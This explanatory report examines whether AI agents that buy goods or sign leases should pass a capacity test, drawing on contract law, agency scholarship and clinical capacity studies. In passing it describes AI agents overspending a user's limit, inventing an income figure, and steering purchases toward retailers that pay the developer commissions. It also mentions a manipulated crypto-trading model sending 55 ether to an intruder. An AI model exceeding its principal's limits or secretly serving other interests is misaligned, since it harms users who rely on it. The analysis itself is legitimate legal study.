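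### When the agent buys the wrong vacuum cleaner

Suppose a shopper in Michigan tells an AI agent to buy a vacuum cleaner for thick carpets for up to $200, and the agent orders a $180 model made for hard floors. It does not matter under section 14 of the uniform act that the shopper never saw the order, and the order probably counts as the shopper's act under section 9. Section 10 is unlikely to help the shopper, who made no error in dealing with the store's software. The ordinary law of mistake is also unlikely to help, because the store received a normal order for a product that many people want.

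The shopper therefore probably owes $180, though the store's returns policy may allow a return. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, which protects them from a poor choice whether they or their software made it. That right does not cover home rentals, so it would not help with the lease.

If Michigan adopted the model law with article 8, the result would probably be the same. Shopping agents often choose unsuitable products, so a user could reasonably expect an unsuitable choice, and the store had no reason to suspect a mistake. The result could change if the store's chatbot had told the agent that the product suited thick carpets. The shopper could then argue, as in *Moffatt*, that the store was responsible for a false statement. A court would have to decide whether a buyer can rely on a statement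 that only their software read.

### When the agent spends too much

Now suppose the agent buys a suitable vacuum cleaner for $195 plus $45 for delivery, a total of $240. The shopper has a better argument this time, because the agent broke a clear limit. A human agent would have had no actual authority to spend that much. But the store saw only the shopper's account and a saved card, so it could argue that the agent appeared to have authority. It could also rely on the comments to section 9, which treat the software as the shopper's tool.

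Under article 7 of the model law, the shopper could argue that they used the system only for purchases of up to $200. This argument is unlikely to succeed because the guide does not require users to know about each step, and an unexpected result is not enough to prevent attribution. Article 8 looks more useful because the shopper could not reasonably have expected the agent to exceed $200 if the developer had described it as a firm limit.

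The remaining condition, which concerns the store, may depend on how the agent checked out. If the agent filled in the ordinary web pages, the store probably could not have known about the limit, and the sale stands. If the agent sent the limit along with the order, as some payment mandates allow, the store should have noticed that $240 was too much, and the shopper could refuse the purchase. The outcomes differ because the store had different information, although the agent was equally able and made the same mistake in both cases.

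A hotel buying the same vacuum cleaner might do better under the European Law Institute's draft terms. If its contract with the supplier defined an unexpected outcome as a departure from the limits the user had set, the $240 order would count as unexpected even if the supplier didn't know about the limit. The hard-floor model would count only if the hotel had entered the floor type as a limit.

In each case the buyer also has to prove what they told the agent. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* points out that the records may be split between the user's device, the user's account and systems that an outside AI provider controls. A shopper who cannot retrieve the original instruction may be unable to prove they set a $200 limit, and few people would go to court over the extra $40.

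## Scholarly arguments for and against a capacity requirement

Under the statutes and cases on automated contracts, an AI agent's skill hardly affects whether a purchase binds its user. Some legal scholars think this is right, because the law has no reason to examine the abilities of a tool. Others think software could satisfy legal tests designed for minds, and others think a contract makes no sense without a mind behind it. Few of these scholars discuss a capacity threshold directly, but each position has implications for one.

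### Software as a tool

Deborah DeMott, lead author of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that it makes no legal difference how sophisticated an AI tool is or how independently it works. The law defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The agent consents to act for the principal, owes the principal loyalty and may have to pay for losses. Software is not a person and can do none of this, so DeMott calls it "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Mik (2026) reviews the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI* and largely agrees with it.

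If an AI agent is only a tool, like the pen used to sign a lease, then a capacity threshold for AI agents is a category mistake, because the concept of capacity doesn't apply to tools.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, a working paper from the National University of Singapore, Seng and Tan (2021) reach the same conclusion. They borrow an example from the Restatement, in which an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from the local shop and pays the shop later. If the dog goes on its own initiative one day, the owner still owes for the beer, because the owner has bought it by means of the dog, which is not the owner's agent.

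Seng and Tan point out that a child can be a legal agent only if the child understands enough to consent to the role and carry out the task. They are replying to writers who cite child agents as a reason to treat software as a legal agent. They also deny that surprising behaviour is a sign of independence. When the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course 37 seconds after launch, nobody knew why at first. Investigators traced the failure to a simple software bug, so the rocket had done what people had programmed it to do.

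Seng and Tan's argument is partly out of date. In 2021 they described all existing software agents as weak AI that could not handle a wide variety of new tasks, but a single general-purpose model can now shop, write software and plan a holiday. Their conclusion does not depend on this limit, because they would deny legal agency even to conscious software until the law recognised it as a person.

The tool argument is persuasive on whether the user owes the price, but ability still matters to other legal questions. How well brakes and autopilots work, for example, matters a great deal in law. Seng and Tan accept that users may be liable in negligence if they are careless in selecting, testing, operating or monitoring their software. If an agent invents an income figure on a rental application and the landlord loses money, a court might ask whether the tenant should have trusted the agent with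 the form. Defenders of the tool view can answer that the law treats every tool this way, so AI agents need no special threshold. That answer, like Ulpian's reason for holding shipowners liable, suits a company that can test its software more than it suits a shopper.

### Software as an agent without personality

Chopra and White (2011), in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argue that the law could treat software as a legal agent without making it a person. Software exercises discretion, as human agents do, and may make a choice its user would not have made. Human agents need very little legal capacity of their own, so Chopra and White reason that the law could recognise software's authority to make contracts for its user, even if the software cannot hold rights or owe duties.

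Chopra and White think this would also assign losses to the right party. They distinguish three kinds of error. In a specification error, the user gives the wrong rule, for example by typing $2,000 instead of $200. In an induction error, the agent makes a contract that the user did not authorise and would object to, perhaps adding an extended warranty because the user once bought one. In a malfunction, a fault stops the user's rules from working, so the agent ignores the $200 limit. Under their proposal, the user would bear the loss from specification errors. For induction errors and malfunctions, the user or the seller would bear the loss at first but could recover it from the company that operates the agent. They object that treating the software as merely the user's tool would make the user primarily liable for all three.

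Seng and Tan reply by reworking Chopra and White's example of an eBay auction. The seller, the bidder and eBay each use software there, but eBay develops and operates all of it, so eBay is responsible for a malfunction whether or not the software is anyone's legal agent. The reply works for eBay, but not when one company supplies an AI agent that shops at another company's store and the store had no part in the fault. Chopra and White's objection therefore still applies to most of today's shopping agents, although a legislature could let users recover losses from developers without changing the legal status of software.

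Treating software as a legal agent would also have a drawback for its users. Agency law generally treats principals as knowing the important facts their agents know. If a tenant's software agent had opened a survey that mentioned damp, the landlord could argue that the tenant knew about the damp. DeMott thinks such a rule could simplify litigation, but Mik is cautious because lawyers developed it for human knowledge and it is difficult to extract the information stored in a neural network. A log of the pages the agent opened would be easier to use as evidence.

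### Intention without a mind

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can give weight to what software does even though software has no mind. In their view, courts use the idea of intention for practical purposes, such as deciding which exchanges count as contracts and who deserves blame. Judges infer intentions from conduct because they cannot observe them directly, and they attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds either. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer.

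Gervais and Nay conclude that courts could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, depending on a list of factors. In their two experiments, AI agents kept pursuing a goal through repeated failures and developed negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. Under their approach, AI systems would still not become persons, and the law would attribute the systems' conduct to identifiable people or companies.

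Similar reasoning could support a capacity threshold. If outward behaviour is enough to show intention, it may be enough to show understanding.

However, wrongly attributing ability to an AI agent is more dangerous than attributing to a company an intention that nobody there had. A court that attributes such an intention is holding the company to the impression it gave. But a regulator that overestimates an agent's ability lets it do more than it should, and people are harmed as a result, for example by being bound to a bad lease. A functional test of ability therefore has to predict how the agent will behave in future, which is difficult.

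### Partial legal capacity

German scholars have proposed giving software a legal status between a thing and a person, called partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*). An entity with this status has only some of the rights or powers of a legal person. A common example is an unborn child, which can inherit under German law if it is later born alive. Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, recommends this status for autonomous systems.

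In *Digital Personhood?*, a post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog, Teubner (2018) proposes basing software's legal status on the kind of risk it creates. When software makes its own decisions, he would give it limited legal personhood, so that it could represent its user without being a full legal person. When a human and a program work so closely that their contributions are hard to separate, he would treat them as an association. When many connected programs cause harm together, he would treat them as a risk pool, a group that shares losses.

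Teubner suggests that the legal criterion for limited personhood is likely to be decision under uncertainty. This is a kind of threshold, but it tests for independence rather than skill, so an agent that compares forty flats and picks the worst would still meet it.

In *Legal Personhood*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Martin (2025) describes two proposals that come closer to a capacity threshold. Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor outline a gradual route to legal personality for AI systems that meet certain technical standards. The law would give effect to these systems' contracts and limit the liability of users and owners to the resources they had committed to the system. Diana Mocanu would give sufficiently capable systems a limited "capacity to act in the law". These systems would have their own assets and certificates showing which technical standards they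 met, and they might have to be insured. A system's certification would determine how much care the law expected of it.

Mocanu's proposal comes closest in this literature to a test that software must pass before making binding decisions. Its weakness, like that of the Roman peculium, is that a landlord could recover only what the fund contained. Software can also lose the money it holds. Martin gives the example of AIXBT, a language model that runs an account on the social network X and can send cryptocurrency. Someone broke into its dashboard and got it to send them 55 ether, worth about $100,000. But a legislature could require certification without a separate fund or a cap on liability, leaving users and developers fully liable.

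### Contracts between zombies

All these proposals assume that software can produce something worth treating as an agreement. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, doubts this. Suppose one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts, though no human intended either to do so. The exchange looks like a contract. If contracts depended only on outward signs, as law students often learn, courts would have to enforce it, a result Toomey finds absurd.

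Hoffman explains Toomey's two reasons in *Agentic...Zombies?*, a blog post on the article. First, words that nobody intended may have no meaning, just as clouds that happened to form a sentence would not communicate anything. Second, even if the words had meaning, the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on promises, all depend on the mental states of persons. Toomey concludes that outward signs matter only as evidence of what people actually agreed. On this reading, Zehmer lost because judges could not trust his later claim that he had been joking.

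If Toomey is right, a good score on a test about leases could never qualify software to make an agreement of its own. John Linarelli, whose article Jotwell reviews, is more open to a future AI being a party to contracts, but thinks it should show human-like cognitive abilities before the law recognises it.

Hoffman agrees with much of Toomey's theory but thinks it has little to offer in realistic disputes. Section 14 of the uniform act already lets electronic agents form contracts, and disputes are likely to involve people who deployed the software. In one of Hoffman's examples, a company's purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes the company cover certain losses of its suppliers. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. The company authorised the agent but never knew about the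 clause, and the suppliers have relied on the deals. Hoffman argues that if "my agent did it" were a good defence, companies would use agents more aggressively and disclaim more of the agents' actions.

Toomey can deal with some of these cases because he accepts that two people may agree to be bound by a program's output, in which case a court would be enforcing their agreement. A tenant who tells an agent to sign a lease does intend to rent something, but it is unclear whether that intention extends to a clause forbidding pets. The agent's ability could help a court decide, because the signature of an agent with a good record of following its users' wishes is better evidence of what the tenant wanted than an erratic agent's signature. Under Toomey's theory, ability could therefore play a modest role in disputes without any agent having to pass a test first.

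### Using agency law to find problems

Other scholars use agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines it with the economics of delegation. An agent often knows things its principal does not, has discretion, may serve other interests and may delegate work to others. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has not said which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent or whether it may delegate part of the job.

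Principals can reward human agents, monitor them and go to court if necessary. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This supports checking AI agents before purchase, since they may be harder to discipline afterwards. Kolt himself recommends new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to establish who is liable for them.

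In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat agency law as a list of harms and look to software engineering for ways to avoid them. AI agents often act through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. The company that runs an API decides which requests to accept, so a payment company could refuse any request above the user's limit. Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain their plans before they act, which would give users a chance to catch mistakes.

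Controls like these reduce the need for capable agents. An agent that cannot spend more than $200 need not understand the limit. But most of the agent orders that Forter counted went through stores' ordinary web pages, where the store has no API to check the agent's request against the agent's instructions. A spending limit also doesn't ensure that a flat suits the tenant, and a tenant who relies on the agent's explanation needs it to be right.

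### An able agent with divided loyalties

Desai and Riedl point out that computer scientists' theory of agents has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty that human agents owe. Cheong's *Agents Aren't Agents* explains why loyalty is hard to achieve in practice. The company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user all influence what the agent does. If the developer's instructions conflict with the user's, the developer's generally take priority, for safety and security.

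Complete loyalty to the user would be dangerous. Cheong warns of "AI henchmen" that carry out any order, including illegal ones. Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), want developers to design AI agents for high-stakes settings to refuse illegal actions, even when these would help their principals. They argue that the law could impose duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. An agent would also need to be able to work out which laws apply in order to obey them reliably.

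Other conflicts of interest have nothing to do with safety. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they have extensive and lasting influence over agents that supposedly act for the user. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer that configures a shopping agent to favour retailers who share revenue with the developer, a setting the user never sees. Lee argues that existing agency law cannot deal adequately with such developers, but would adapt its duties to cover them rather than abandon it.

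Tests of human capacity do not examine loyalty, because they usually concern people making decisions for themselves. A disloyal AI agent could therefore pass them all. An agent renting a flat for someone, for example, could explain the lease correctly, account for the tenant's dog, and then choose a suitable flat because its landlord pays the agent's developer a commission. Greater ability might only make this bias harder to notice. A tester could look for it by giving the agent the same request with and without a commission on offer and comparing its choices. A threshold that included this check would partly resemble conflict-of-interest rules for financial advisers, which capacity law has no reason to contain.

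### Legal personality or someone to sue

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, considers legal personality for AI as a possible answer to liability gaps, where an AI system causes harm and no person is liable. In one example, a household robot injures a baby while cleaning. Its makers had designed it to avoid harming people, and it had never harmed anyone in an enormous number of tests. Even if a court found the injury foreseeable, makers who had taken all reasonable precautions would not be negligent, so the family might receive no compensation.

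This example is awkward for supporters of a capacity threshold because a developer whose agent had passed an official test could use the result as evidence of reasonable care. A tenant with a bad lease might then find it harder to win compensation. Legislators would have to decide whether passing the test gave the developer a defence. Compulsory insurance that paid regardless of fault might help the tenant more than the test would.

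The Law Commission sets out arguments for and against giving AI systems legal personality, without making a proposal. Legal personality could fill liability gaps and encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' liabilities. But developers might use AI systems to shield themselves from liability, and it would be complicated to give a system enough money of its own to pay claims. The commission mentions autonomy, awareness and intentionality as possible criteria, and notes that drawing the line would be difficult. It also doubts that current systems are advanced enough.

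Those three criteria would not show whether a system makes good decisions. The commission recognises that skill raises a separate problem. If an AI system had its own duty to take reasonable care, a court would need a standard to judge it by. A human professional may be a poor comparison for software that is better than people at some parts of a job and worse at others.

Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), companies, Hindu idols, rivers and Islamic endowments can all be legal persons, but they operate through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. AI agents can act in practice without an identifiable human in that role. Rajagopalan tests five kinds of liability, including negligence and strict liability, and finds that all fail when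 nobody can identify an agent's developer or deployer. Making such an agent a legal person would give a claimant a defendant to name, but no representative to question, no assets to claim and no way to stop the agent.

Rajagopalan would instead adapt the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars. The adapted rules would cover registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the system's life, and suspension. A legislature could make a test of ability one condition of registration, but even an excellent agent would need a human who is responsible for it. People who want to stay anonymous will not register voluntarily, so the scheme would probably work only if banks and stores refused to deal with unregistered agents.

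Some legislators want to rule out legal personality for AI altogether. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* quotes an Ohio bill that would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood". Such a law would probably conflict with Mocanu's limited capacity to act, but not necessarily with a test of ability.

### Whom a capacity rule would protect

Even if a test of ability is a good idea, "capacity" may be the wrong name for it. Capacity rules mainly protect the person whose ability is in doubt, but an AI agent doesn't bear the losses from a bad purchase or lease. A rule about its ability would protect the user, who may be a capable adult, and perhaps the other party, such as a store or landlord.

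This difference creates a problem when an AI agent fails to meet the capacity requirement. In *Gibbons v Wright*, only the two sisters or their representatives could cancel the documents, because the rule existed for the sisters' benefit. If an incapable AI agent's contracts were voidable, the law would have to give someone other than the agent the right to cancel them.

A user with that right could send a poor agent to buy concert tickets, keep the ones that rose in value and cancel the rest. A shrewd teenager can sometimes do much the same, but the law tolerates this to protect young people in general. There is less reason to protect an adult who chose a bad agent, and Hoffman's concern about strategic behaviour applies strongly to that case. If the store had the right instead, it could use the agent's incompetence to escape a price it regretted. Making the contract void would avoid both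 problems, but it would also undo bargains that suited everyone.

Supporters of the analogy can reply that the method of capacity law is useful even if its purpose is different. The steps the judges followed in *JB* do not require the decision-maker to be the person who needs protection. The law also has rules that protect people from unsuitable representatives, such as the conditions for holding a lasting power of attorney. This is a reasonable defence of the test, but it does not justify the remedy. The conditions for attorneys also rely on age and bankruptcy, so they are not a precedent for a functional test.

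### A product standard or a licence

If failing the test did not affect the contract, a capacity threshold would look much like a product standard or a licence. A product standard sets requirements that a product must meet before a company can sell it. A licence allows a particular person or company to do something, and a regulator can revoke it. The table compares both with such a threshold.

| | Capacity rule for people | Product standard | Licence | Threshold for AI agents |
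|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | One person and one decision | A type of product | A person or company | One version of an agent and one kind of decision |
| Usual time of the test | When someone doubts the person's ability | Before sale | Before the activity starts | Before use, and again after major updates |
| Main beneficiary | The person whose ability is in doubt | Buyers and bystanders | Clients and the public | The user, and perhaps the counterparty |
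| Usual result of failure | Someone else decides, or the decision can be undone | The company cannot sell the product | The applicant cannot carry on the activity | The developer cannot offer the agent for that kind of decision |

The threshold most resembles a product standard. It would be closer to a licence if each developer needed a regulator's permission and could lose it when its agents began to fail.

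People who think attribution and liability are enough would not want a standard or a licence either. They argue that the contract binds the user, the user can claim from whoever caused the loss, and liability gives developers a reason to test. Developers also know more about their products than a regulator does, and can improve their tests without waiting for new rules. This argument is convincing for buying a vacuum cleaner, especially where the buyer can return it.

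The argument is weaker when claims do not reach the developer. Cheong notes that providers' terms often require arbitration, bar class actions and cap damages. A legislature could ban such terms, which might be simpler than designing a capacity test for AI agents. Even then, a tenant whose agent had leased the wrong flat would have to keep paying rent until the claim was resolved.

Calling the threshold a product standard would have some advantages. It would make the developer responsible for passing the test and avoid any suggestion that software is a kind of person. But drafters who started from ordinary product standards could easily lose some useful ideas from capacity law. Product standards usually concern performance in typical use, whereas capacity law deals with a particular person and decision. An agent with a good average score might still be bad at finding flats for wheelchair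 users. Drafters could also lose capacity law's tolerance of unusual choices.

A regulator could borrow the Mental Capacity Act's rule about support and test what an agent can do with help. An agent that is not reliable enough to sign a lease alone might still be trusted to find the flat, explain the terms and wait for the tenant to approve them.

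## Studies of how well capacity tests work on people

A regulator that tested AI agents before letting them sign leases would need an accurate test of ability. Psychiatrists and psychologists have spent decades trying to build one for people, mostly for hospital patients who must accept or refuse treatment. Trained interviewers can score a patient's answers consistently, but doctors often disagree about whether the same patient is able to decide. There is much less evidence that people who do well in the interview go on to decide well.

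### Four abilities and a twenty-minute interview

*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with gangrene in her left foot. Her surgeon recommends amputating the leg below the knee. She refuses, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. But her doctor has noticed her becoming more confused over the past year and thinks she may be depressed.

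Appelbaum, a psychiatrist, and the psychologist Thomas Grisso built their tests around four abilities that US law generally requires. Understanding means grasping what the doctor has explained. Appreciation means accepting that the information applies to oneself. A patient lacks it if she can define gangrene but insists that her own black toes are just dirty. Reasoning means comparing the options and their consequences. Expressing a choice means settling on an answer without constantly reversing it. The English statutory test is similar, and its requirement to use or weigh information roughly covers appreciation.

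The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment tests these abilities in a structured interview of about 20 minutes. *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging* (2025), a review of research on older adults, found it in 22 articles, more than any other measure. The interviewer explains the patient's condition and the possible treatments, then asks, for example, what the risks of the recommended treatment are. Each answer scores 2 if adequate, 1 if partial and 0 if inadequate. The woman with gangrene might score 2 if she named infection and difficulty walking afterwards, or 1 if she said only that operations can go wrong.

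The maximum scores are 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (2024) points out that the manual provides no total score or pass mark. The assessor has to combine the four scores with everything else they know about the patient.

### Different abilities, different patients

The largest early evidence comes from *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1995), which used three longer instruments to test 75 hospital patients with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. The study also tested an equal number of healthy people from the same communities, matched to the patients by age, sex, race, education and occupation.

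When a patient said that treatment could not help, the interviewer tested appreciation by posing a hypothetical question that removed the patient's reason. If a patient thought no drug could work because none had worked before, the interviewer might ask them to imagine a new drug that had helped most similar patients. Patients scored low only if they held rigidly to their belief, not merely for rejecting treatment.

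Most people in every group did reasonably well on the tests. According to Appelbaum's later summary, about half of patients in hospital with acute schizophrenia are impaired in at least one ability, compared with 20–25% of those with depression. The study may understate how common impairment is, because doctors asked the researchers not to approach some of the most disturbed patients.

Whether a person was found to be impaired depended heavily on which ability the researchers measured. The systematic review *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* gives figures for 92 patients with depression, of whom 5 were impaired in understanding, 11 in appreciation and 7 in reasoning. Twenty-two patients were impaired in at least one of these abilities, and only one of them in more than one. A test of understanding alone would have missed 17 of the 22.

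*Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which analyses the same groups, found that people who passed the hardest test of these abilities did not always pass the easier ones, contrary to what some lawyers and doctors had assumed. Other conditions produce other patterns. In *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* (2026), patients scored lower than healthy people on understanding but did not differ significantly in appreciation, reasoning or making a choice.

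An AI agent's pattern of abilities could differ from that of any group of patients. A developer who showed that an agent understands leases would still have to test whether it applies that understanding to a particular tenant.

### Where to put the pass mark

Grisso and Appelbaum counted a score as impaired if it was at least two standard deviations below the average for everyone in the study. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of people score that low. This cutoff is statistically convenient, but it doesn't mark a change in how people make decisions.

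*Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Of 37 patients with Alzheimer's disease, 31 fell short on at least one ability when thresholds were based on the scores of healthy people, compared with 23 when they were based on expert judgement. Eight patients therefore passed or failed on the same answers, depending on the method.

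Appelbaum argues that the pass mark should reflect a "societal judgment" about balancing a patient's freedom against protection from a bad decision. He would disqualify only people who perform at the very bottom of the range, but would set a higher pass mark when the consequences are serious. Researchers can use more data to find out how many people each pass mark would exclude, but society still has to decide how many exclusions are acceptable.

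A pass mark based on an average would be even harder to defend for AI agents, because it is unclear whose average to use. If a regulator compared agents with one another, most would pass even if they all overlooked early-exit clauses. Comparing them with human tenants would set a low standard for reading the small print. It would make more sense to base the pass mark on how many errors users and landlords could tolerate, though the two groups might well disagree about the number.

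### How often doctors agree

*Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (Marson et al., 1997) measured how well five experienced physicians agreed on whether people could consent to treatment. The physicians watched the same videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, without knowing the diagnoses. Agreement was 98% for the healthy people but only 56% for the patients.

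Even 56% overstates the physicians' success, because two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the patients it was 0.14, which was not significantly different from zero. Seven of the ten pairs of physicians disagreed significantly.

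In *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (2000), Marson's team had five physicians judge each person under specific legal standards before giving their own verdict on competency. Agreement on the verdicts for patients rose to 76%, with a kappa of 0.48. Among the legal standards, agreement was highest on whether the patient had expressed a choice (84%) and lowest on whether the patient appreciated the consequences (67%).

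The improvement came from giving physicians explicit criteria, not from a training course, although *Understanding competency standards*, a press release from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, reports that Marson called for formal training. The choice of patients may also have contributed. About half of those in the later study had moderate rather than mild dementia, which probably made their incapacity easier to see. Clinicians in some other settings have agreed more closely than either group of physicians.

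Interviewers agree on scores much more than physicians agree on verdicts. Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues tested 39 psychiatric inpatients for *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (2013) and reported agreement between 0.93 and 1 on individual items, where 1 is perfect. But consistent scoring doesn't make an instrument accurate. Appelbaum notes that different instruments identify different patients as impaired, and that there is no clear standard for checking them. *Assessment of decisional capacity* (2025), a systematic review of instruments that might suit requests for assisted suicide, notes that the MacArthur tool doesn't record anything about the assessor. This is a notable gap because the verdict may depend on who gives it.

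A questionnaire can also do worse than an experienced doctor. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, studied 195 patients on a hospital ward. Apart from patients who were unconscious or severely impaired, a senior psychiatrist judged 14 incapable of consenting. Experienced clinicians identified eight of them, and a standard questionnaire identified only five. The numbers are small, and the psychiatrist may have been wrong about some patients.

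Testers of AI agents could automate the scoring, which would remove most disagreement about individual answers. They would still disagree about borderline agents, for which a threshold matters most.

### Tests of financial decisions

Tests of financial ability are closer to what buying and signing require. Some are performance tests, such as the Financial Capacity Instrument from Marson's research group, which has people carry out everyday money tasks. Others are interviews about a decision. *Can Changes in Financial Performance Be Used in the Diagnosis of Neurocognitive Disorders?* (2024), a systematic review, finds that performance tests show the deficits of people with dementia more clearly than interviews do.

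Researchers dispute which kind of evidence should decide legal capacity. *Conceptualisation of financial capability in adults with acquired cognitive impairment* (2025) cites an Australian group that relies on whether people understand and appreciate the information, not on how well they perform tasks. This protects people who can no longer add up a bill but know why they want to sell their house. The distinction matters less to an AI agent's user, because an agent that discusses a bill intelligently but pays it twice still costs the user money.

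The Lichtenberg Financial Decision Rating Scale asks older people about a real decision they are making instead of an invented one. According to *The WALLET Study*, it covers the four abilities as well as the person's financial situation, psychological vulnerability and exposure to pressure from others. A similar test for an AI agent would look at the actual lease and tenant, and at whether a pushy landlord could talk the agent into signing.

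How well these scales predict conduct is less clear. On a short version of the scale, a score of five or more indicates high risk. Campbell and Lichtenberg (2019), in *The LFDSS Detects High-Risk Financial Decision-Making in Cognitively Vulnerable Older Adults*, gave it to 73 healthy people and 45 with cognitive impairment, and the impaired group reached that score significantly more often. This result links the score to impairment but does not show that the impaired people made worse deals.

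Campbell and Lichtenberg (2020) report in *A Short Screening Measure of Contextual Vulnerability for Financial Exploitation* that a related 17-item scale distinguishes older people who have suffered financial exploitation from those who have not. Some of their participants had sought financial coaching after a scam or theft. These people may score as vulnerable partly because losing their savings made them worry about money. To show that the scale predicts exploitation, researchers would have to test people first and follow them afterwards.

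Financial exploitation is difficult to study because it is uncommon and victims often don't report it, as Weissberger, Engel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Hebrew version of the financial exploitation vulnerability scale*. Testing an AI agent is much easier because a tester can stage enough fraudulent listings for a statistically reliable result and count how often the agent pays a deposit. Nobody could ethically do this to a pensioner with real savings.

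### AI models as assessors and as patients

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' assessments with those of medical boards made up of three specialists. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were given written summaries of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment. For each adult, each model had to choose between full guardianship, three narrower legal grounds for restricting or protecting the person, and no guardianship.

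Kappa between the models and the boards ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. That is higher than among Marson's physicians, but the task was easier in some ways. Specialists had already examined each person and written up the findings, so the models didn't have to interview anyone. The boards had also recommended full guardianship for 102 of the 112 people with dementia, so an assessor who looked only at the diagnosis would have agreed with the boards about most of them.

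The models did worst on people who needed help because of old age, disability or serious illness. Turkish law lets these people request guardianship for themselves. The models matched the board in only about 30% of such cases, and usually recommended full guardianship on grounds of mental disorder instead. Aydogan and colleagues attribute this partly to the models overweighting diagnoses and partly to the summaries not mentioning whether the person had asked for a guardian. When the researchers reran all the cases about a month later, the models gave the same answer 94–97% of the time, so they must have repeated most of their mistakes.

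No published study appears to have given an AI model a capacity interview as the patient. The nearest equivalent is a study in the BMJ's 2024 Christmas issue, which Scimex's *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of early dementia* summarises. Researchers gave chatbots a screening test for cognitive impairment on which 26 out of 30 is generally normal. ChatGPT 4o scored 26 and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. The chatbots did worst on visual and empathy tasks. Those models are long out of date, and a low score did not mean that a model had dementia. Trouble copying a drawing can be a sign of wider decline in a person, but it may only mean that a chatbot handles images badly. A capacity score would have the same problem, because what it predicts about a person may not hold for software.

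### Fluent answers

*Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies* (2025) warns that the MacArthur tool, a capacity interview, may put people with dementia at a disadvantage because it relies so much on verbal ability. That reliance probably gives AI agents an advantage.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Both stages reward the model for producing what a person who understood the question would write, and capacity interviewers listen for the same kind of answer. The collection may include published interview questions and descriptions of good answers. This training can also produce real ability, but a good explanation from a model is weaker evidence of that ability than the same explanation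 from a patient.

Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, asked AI models and human experts to judge how much support people with neurodevelopmental disorders needed. On a questionnaire about intellectual humility, meaning willingness to admit that one may be wrong, the models averaged 41 points and the experts 29. But the scores were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. A regulator should therefore give little weight to an agent's assurance that it knows its limits.

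Appreciation is the ability most likely to be missing when an answer is fluent. An AI agent has no health or housing of its own, so the nearest equivalent is whether it applies what it knows to its user's situation. Suppose a tenant mentions in passing that her employer may move her to another city in spring. When asked about leaving early, the agent explains exactly why a fixed twelve-month lease would be risky for her. But the question prompted the agent to consider this risk, and nobody will ask it that question when it is choosing a flat alone.

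A better test would change the premise, as the MacArthur researchers did. The tester would give the agent two searches, mention the possible move in only one, and score the leases the agent signs while ignoring its explanation.

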